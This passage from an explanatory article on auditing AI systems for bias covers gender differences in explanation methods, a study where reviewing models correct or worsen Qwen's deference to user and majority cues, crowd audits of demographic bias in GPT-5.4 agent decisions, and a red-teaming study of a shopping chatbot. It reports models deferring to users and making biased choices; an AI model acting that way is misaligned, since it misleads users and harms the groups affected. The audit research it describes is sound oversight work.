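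Of 5,040 combinations of data, model, method, measure and training run, 72.4% showed a statistically significant gender difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The difference was also considerable in 54.8%, but the threshold for "considerable" was low. At that threshold, a randomly chosen explanation from the higher-scoring gender would score higher than one from the other gender only about 56% of the time.

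The differences persisted when the researchers trained two models from scratch on only the balanced sentence pairs. They conclude that the explanation methods are partly responsible, which is plausible. But a classifier might also rely on more words in sentences about women, which would change the comprehensiveness scores even if every explanation were perfect. The differences were most common when the task was to identify gender, which is unlike most moderation or hiring tasks. An auditor should still calculate precision and recall separately for each group, which requires a large enough sample from each.

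The choice of auditing model matters too. In *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-72B answered factual questions that came with a misleading cue. A second model then read its reasoning and gave the final answer. Each cue was a claim that most people or leading experts preferred an option, a piece of irrelevant information, or the user's opinion. The table shows the share of correct final answers.

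| Second model | Majority opinion | Expert opinion | Irrelevant information | User's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.830 | 0.665 | 0.955 | 0.655 |
| GPT-4o | 0.887 | 0.828 | 0.940 | 0.640 |
| GLM-5 | 0.575 | 0.715 | 0.930 | 0.890 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.805 | 0.715 |

GPT-4o was the best of five reviewing models for the first three cues, but GLM-5 was much better at correcting deference to the user. Kimi-K2.5 was the hardest to mislead when it answered alone, getting 87.5% right despite the majority cue, yet it made Qwen's answers much worse when it reviewed them. Each figure comes from 200 answers, so gaps of a few points could be chance, but these gaps are far larger. The experiment tested errors of judgement rather than bias against social groups, but it is still a good reason to test an auditing model on every kind of bias it is supposed to find, instead of picking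 the model that seems least biased itself.

### Keeping people in the search

The strongest recent case for involving people in the search for bias comes from crowd auditing, in which many members of the public examine a system's behaviour. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 generated everyday decisions based on a US survey of how people spend their time. It then made each decision while playing 20 characters from each of several races, genders or political groups. The groups' choices differed in 506 cases. For example, only 25% of very conservative characters completed the census online, while all characters in the other political groups did.

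Software did most of this searching. The researchers screened the cases. Then 500 US adults compared pairs drawn from 306 of them, making 8,010 choices about which case in a pair more deserved a review. The study is therefore better evidence for letting people decide which findings to pursue than for having people find biases.

Their priorities reflected more than the size of the difference between groups, which predicted those priorities only for political groups, and only weakly. Participants cared more about cases with high stakes and cases where every character in a group did the same thing. One participant noticed that a trivial decision at a fishing tournament made Native Americans seem less sociable than Hispanic people. An auditor who ranked cases by the size of the difference could easily have ignored this one.

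But the crowd was an unreliable judge. When participants saw the same pair, they agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. Some also accepted stereotypes that seemed realistic to them. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off a siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, while another thought women would behave that way. In another case, every non-binary character insisted on making their own name tag, and the crowd ranked that case 276th out of 306. Alexander and colleagues recommend keeping dissenting opinions alongside the ranking and including people from the groups concerned.

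Some of the 506 cases may be flukes. The researchers tested 804 combinations of activity and type of group, let GPT-5.4 rewrite failures up to three times, and didn't correct for the number of tests. Even without any real bias, up to about 150 combinations could have passed. Most are probably real, however, because the groups' choices fell in a similar order on two other models more than 90% of the time.

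Other work supports giving people a role in discovery. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study with teachers in Hawaiʻi, cites several cases in which users found problems that expert auditors had overlooked. In *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), people who audited search results asked who benefited from the ranking and who was left out, questions that technical tests rarely cover. They became worse at spotting problems once they had come to trust the system.

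Software can make people better at finding a system's failures but also less careful. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, asked 71 people to provoke a shopping chatbot into failures such as unsafe advice or discrimination. With suggestions from AI agents, their success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and they tried a wider range of approaches. But they often accepted the agents' verdicts and draft reports with little change. Reviewers should therefore write down their own judgement before they see the software's.

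### What people have to decide

People have to decide which groups and harms the audit covers. A language model can suggest candidates, but it lacks information about which groups the law protects in a given place or what the classifier's users have complained about. People also have to decide which errors matter more. In the invented audit, 800 of the 2,000 flagged predictions are false alarms. That may be acceptable if a flag only leads to a second look, but not if it automatically reverses a decision.

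People also need to judge whether a detected influence is improper for the task. A lender would struggle to defend the preference for formal writing that Arcuschin and colleagues found in loan decisions, since tone is weak evidence of whether someone will repay. The same preference might be reasonable in hiring for a job that involves writing to clients.

Finally, someone has to decide how large an effect calls for action. Statistical significance doesn't settle this, because a big enough sample can make a trivial effect significant. One benchmark is the US four-fifths rule, which treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. Suppose two groups' approval rates differ by 3.7 percentage points, the size of the religion effect in Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions. That gap passes the rule if the rates are 53.7% and 50%, a ratio of 93%, but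 fails if they are 8.7% and 5%, a ratio of 57%. Even when it passes, the gap means 3,700 fewer approvals for every 100,000 applications from the less favoured group, so passing isn't enough reason to ignore it.

### Dividing the work

Park and colleagues' system automates combining findings from many audits, uses agents to help with tasks such as drafting reports, and leaves the final interpretation to people. A bias audit can divide the work in a similar way. People should set the threshold for action before they see any results, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the results.

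| Step | Task | Done by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the groups and harms to test, and set the size of effect that calls for action | People |
| 2 | Suggest further influences to test, and write the altered texts | Software |
| 3 | Add missing influences, and check a sample of the altered texts | People |
| 4 | Run the audit on copies with planted biases and on one without | Software |
| 5 | Audit the real classifier several times, and keep the findings that recur | Software |
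| 6 | Label random samples of flagged and unflagged predictions without knowing which are which | People |
| 7 | Calculate precision and recall for each group, with intervals | Software |
| 8 | Decide which influences are improper and what to do about them | People |
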